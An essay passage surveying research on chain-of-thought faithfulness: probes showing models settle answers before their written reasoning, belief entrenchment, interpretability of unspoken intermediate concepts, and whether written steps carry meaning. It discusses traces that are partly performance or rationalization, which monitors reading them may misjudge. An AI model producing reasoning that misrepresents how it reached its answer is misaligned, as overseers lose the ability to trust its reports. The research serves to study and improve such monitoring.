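Tracking a model's confidence while it writes can help distinguish reasoning from rationalization. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in three ways. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states, interrupted the models to make them answer early, and had a monitor read the trace for signs of the answer.

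On easy recall questions from MMLU, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could, while the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. Stopping the models once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it saved at most 30%, and Boppana and colleagues describe the models as genuinely reasoning there. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the argument about layers, since recalling a fact takes few sequential steps.

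The models changed course or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes detected large shifts in confidence. So even a trace that is partly for show can contain sentences that reflect a real change of mind.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues asked in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* whether models fix their answers before the trace or during it. They found that on controlled multi-step arithmetic, the models computed their answers during the trace. One would most expect a model to need written intermediate steps on such tasks. Recall questions may well give different results from arithmetic because the trace serves a different purpose in each.

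A model can also start out favoring an answer and then write reasoning that leads to it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimates a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gives each answer without written reasoning. The paper then examines how this belief affects both the reasoning the model writes and how the model uses that reasoning.

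*Martingale Score* tests for this without needing to know the right answers. A rational thinker shouldn't be able to predict which way her own opinion will move. If a model is 70% confident in an answer before it reasons, its confidence afterward should average 70% over many such cases, with some traces raising it and others lowering it. If its confidence reliably rises to 80%, the reasoning is reinforcing the model's initial answer. The study found this pattern, which it calls belief entrenchment, in a range of models and subjects, with forecasting among the more prone.

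Entrenchment is bad reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the text has no effect. If a model's confidence keeps rising as the trace grows, reading the trace back may be raising it. To find out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the confidence changes. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how a model's beliefs change on a logic problem, to identify which parts of a trace influence the answer and which are only there to sound plausible.

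*Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought* reports that preliminary experiments on older models, which had not been trained in reasoning, could not detect any belief updating. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues note in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that a text can be read as a trace of reasoning only if the model's beliefs change consistently as the text progresses. A model fails this condition if it writes "so the sudokus took 40 minutes" but gives that claim the same low probability as before.

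In several of these studies, "belief" means the probability of a final answer. A probe that finds early confidence in 70 doesn't show whether the model also takes the crosswords to have lasted 30 minutes. Written text can affect what follows. Zhang and colleagues changed more than half of each model's answers by swapping the written reasoning. But many sentences in traces for easy questions, which the model writes after it has settled on its answer, probably have no effect.

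### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that models have contents ready for report before they write anything. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, and read its hidden states with the J-lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W × normalize(J × h))

This method adds a matrix, J, to vocabulary projection. J measures how a small change to a hidden state at a given layer would affect the model's top-layer states at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. A high-scoring word is therefore one that the hidden state disposes the model to say at some point, even if not next.

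The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens. When they swapped the part of the hidden states that stood for soccer with the part that stood for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. The answer looks very much like a readout. But the method partly builds in this result, because it selects hidden contents by their effect on what the model says.

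A test with an unspoken step is more informative. The model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the researchers swapped spider for ant, the model answered 6 instead of 8. In 70% of cases, similar swaps on 50 two-step prompts produced the answer that the new intermediate implied. So the model was using the hidden content as well as holding it ready to report. This gives the deflationist a strong example of a thought that affects the model's answer before the model writes the thought down, if it ever does.

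Not everything the model uses is available in this way. When the model named a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it continued the passage instead, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap, so it must have been using information about the language that the swap didn't change. The contents that can be identified with the lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

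Two further results make it harder to treat the words as only a readout. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions from the hidden states at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. This hurt performance on GSM8k problems much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. They suggest that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its hidden states. If so, the text did part of the work of the hidden states, which a report of those states would not do.

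In the other experiment, they trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. They then tested it without interruptions, so it never wrote any. The training still lowered its dishonesty score on one test from 0.25 to 0.07 and made words such as "honestly" and "truth" more active in its hidden states. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22.

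In these models, the hidden contents that matter most for deliberate reasoning are closely tied to words. This complicates the deflationary view that the hidden states are the thought and language only expresses it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tie to words may exist because a language model takes in and produces mostly text, and they expect that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart.

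However, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates those words, so we shouldn't equate the list with the thought that "A spider has eight legs" expresses.

### What the written 30 means to the model

Text may still affect the model without meaning to it what it means to a reader. Filler is a clear example. When a model counts "1 2 3 4 5" while solving an equation, the 3 means three to us, but the model doesn't use it as a number, and the alphabet would have worked about as well.

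The written 30 in "10 × 3 = 30" is more than a readout if changing it changes the total as the arithmetic requires. If it passes the same tests as a decoded vector, anyone who accepts the vector as a subtotal on that evidence should also accept the written 30 as one.

A deflationist can object that the token does nothing until the model has turned it into hidden states, so those states carry the meaning and the token is only a mark. A person's notes also do nothing until someone reads them. On Clark's hybrid view the notes are still part of the thinking, while on Fodor's all the thinking happens in the reader's head. The experiments can't show which view is right, because on both views changing the note will change the result.

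The sampled token can sometimes settle something the hidden states had left open. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3, and samples 20. The early layers at the next position receive 20, and unless the model corrects the mistake, it calculates with 20. It might correct it, because it can still attend to the question and to lower-layer states in which 30 was the better candidate. But if it doesn't, no earlier hidden state had settled on the number it then uses, so the 20 can't have been just a readout of an existing belief.

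The claim that text never had the content we ascribe to it is therefore true of filler, doubtful for rationalizations, and false of a step whose effects depend on its content. Still, the deflationist is right about at least one number in Carmen's solution. The model reads the 30 back to add it to the 40, but if it stops after writing 70, the 70 is only a readout, because the model never reads it back.
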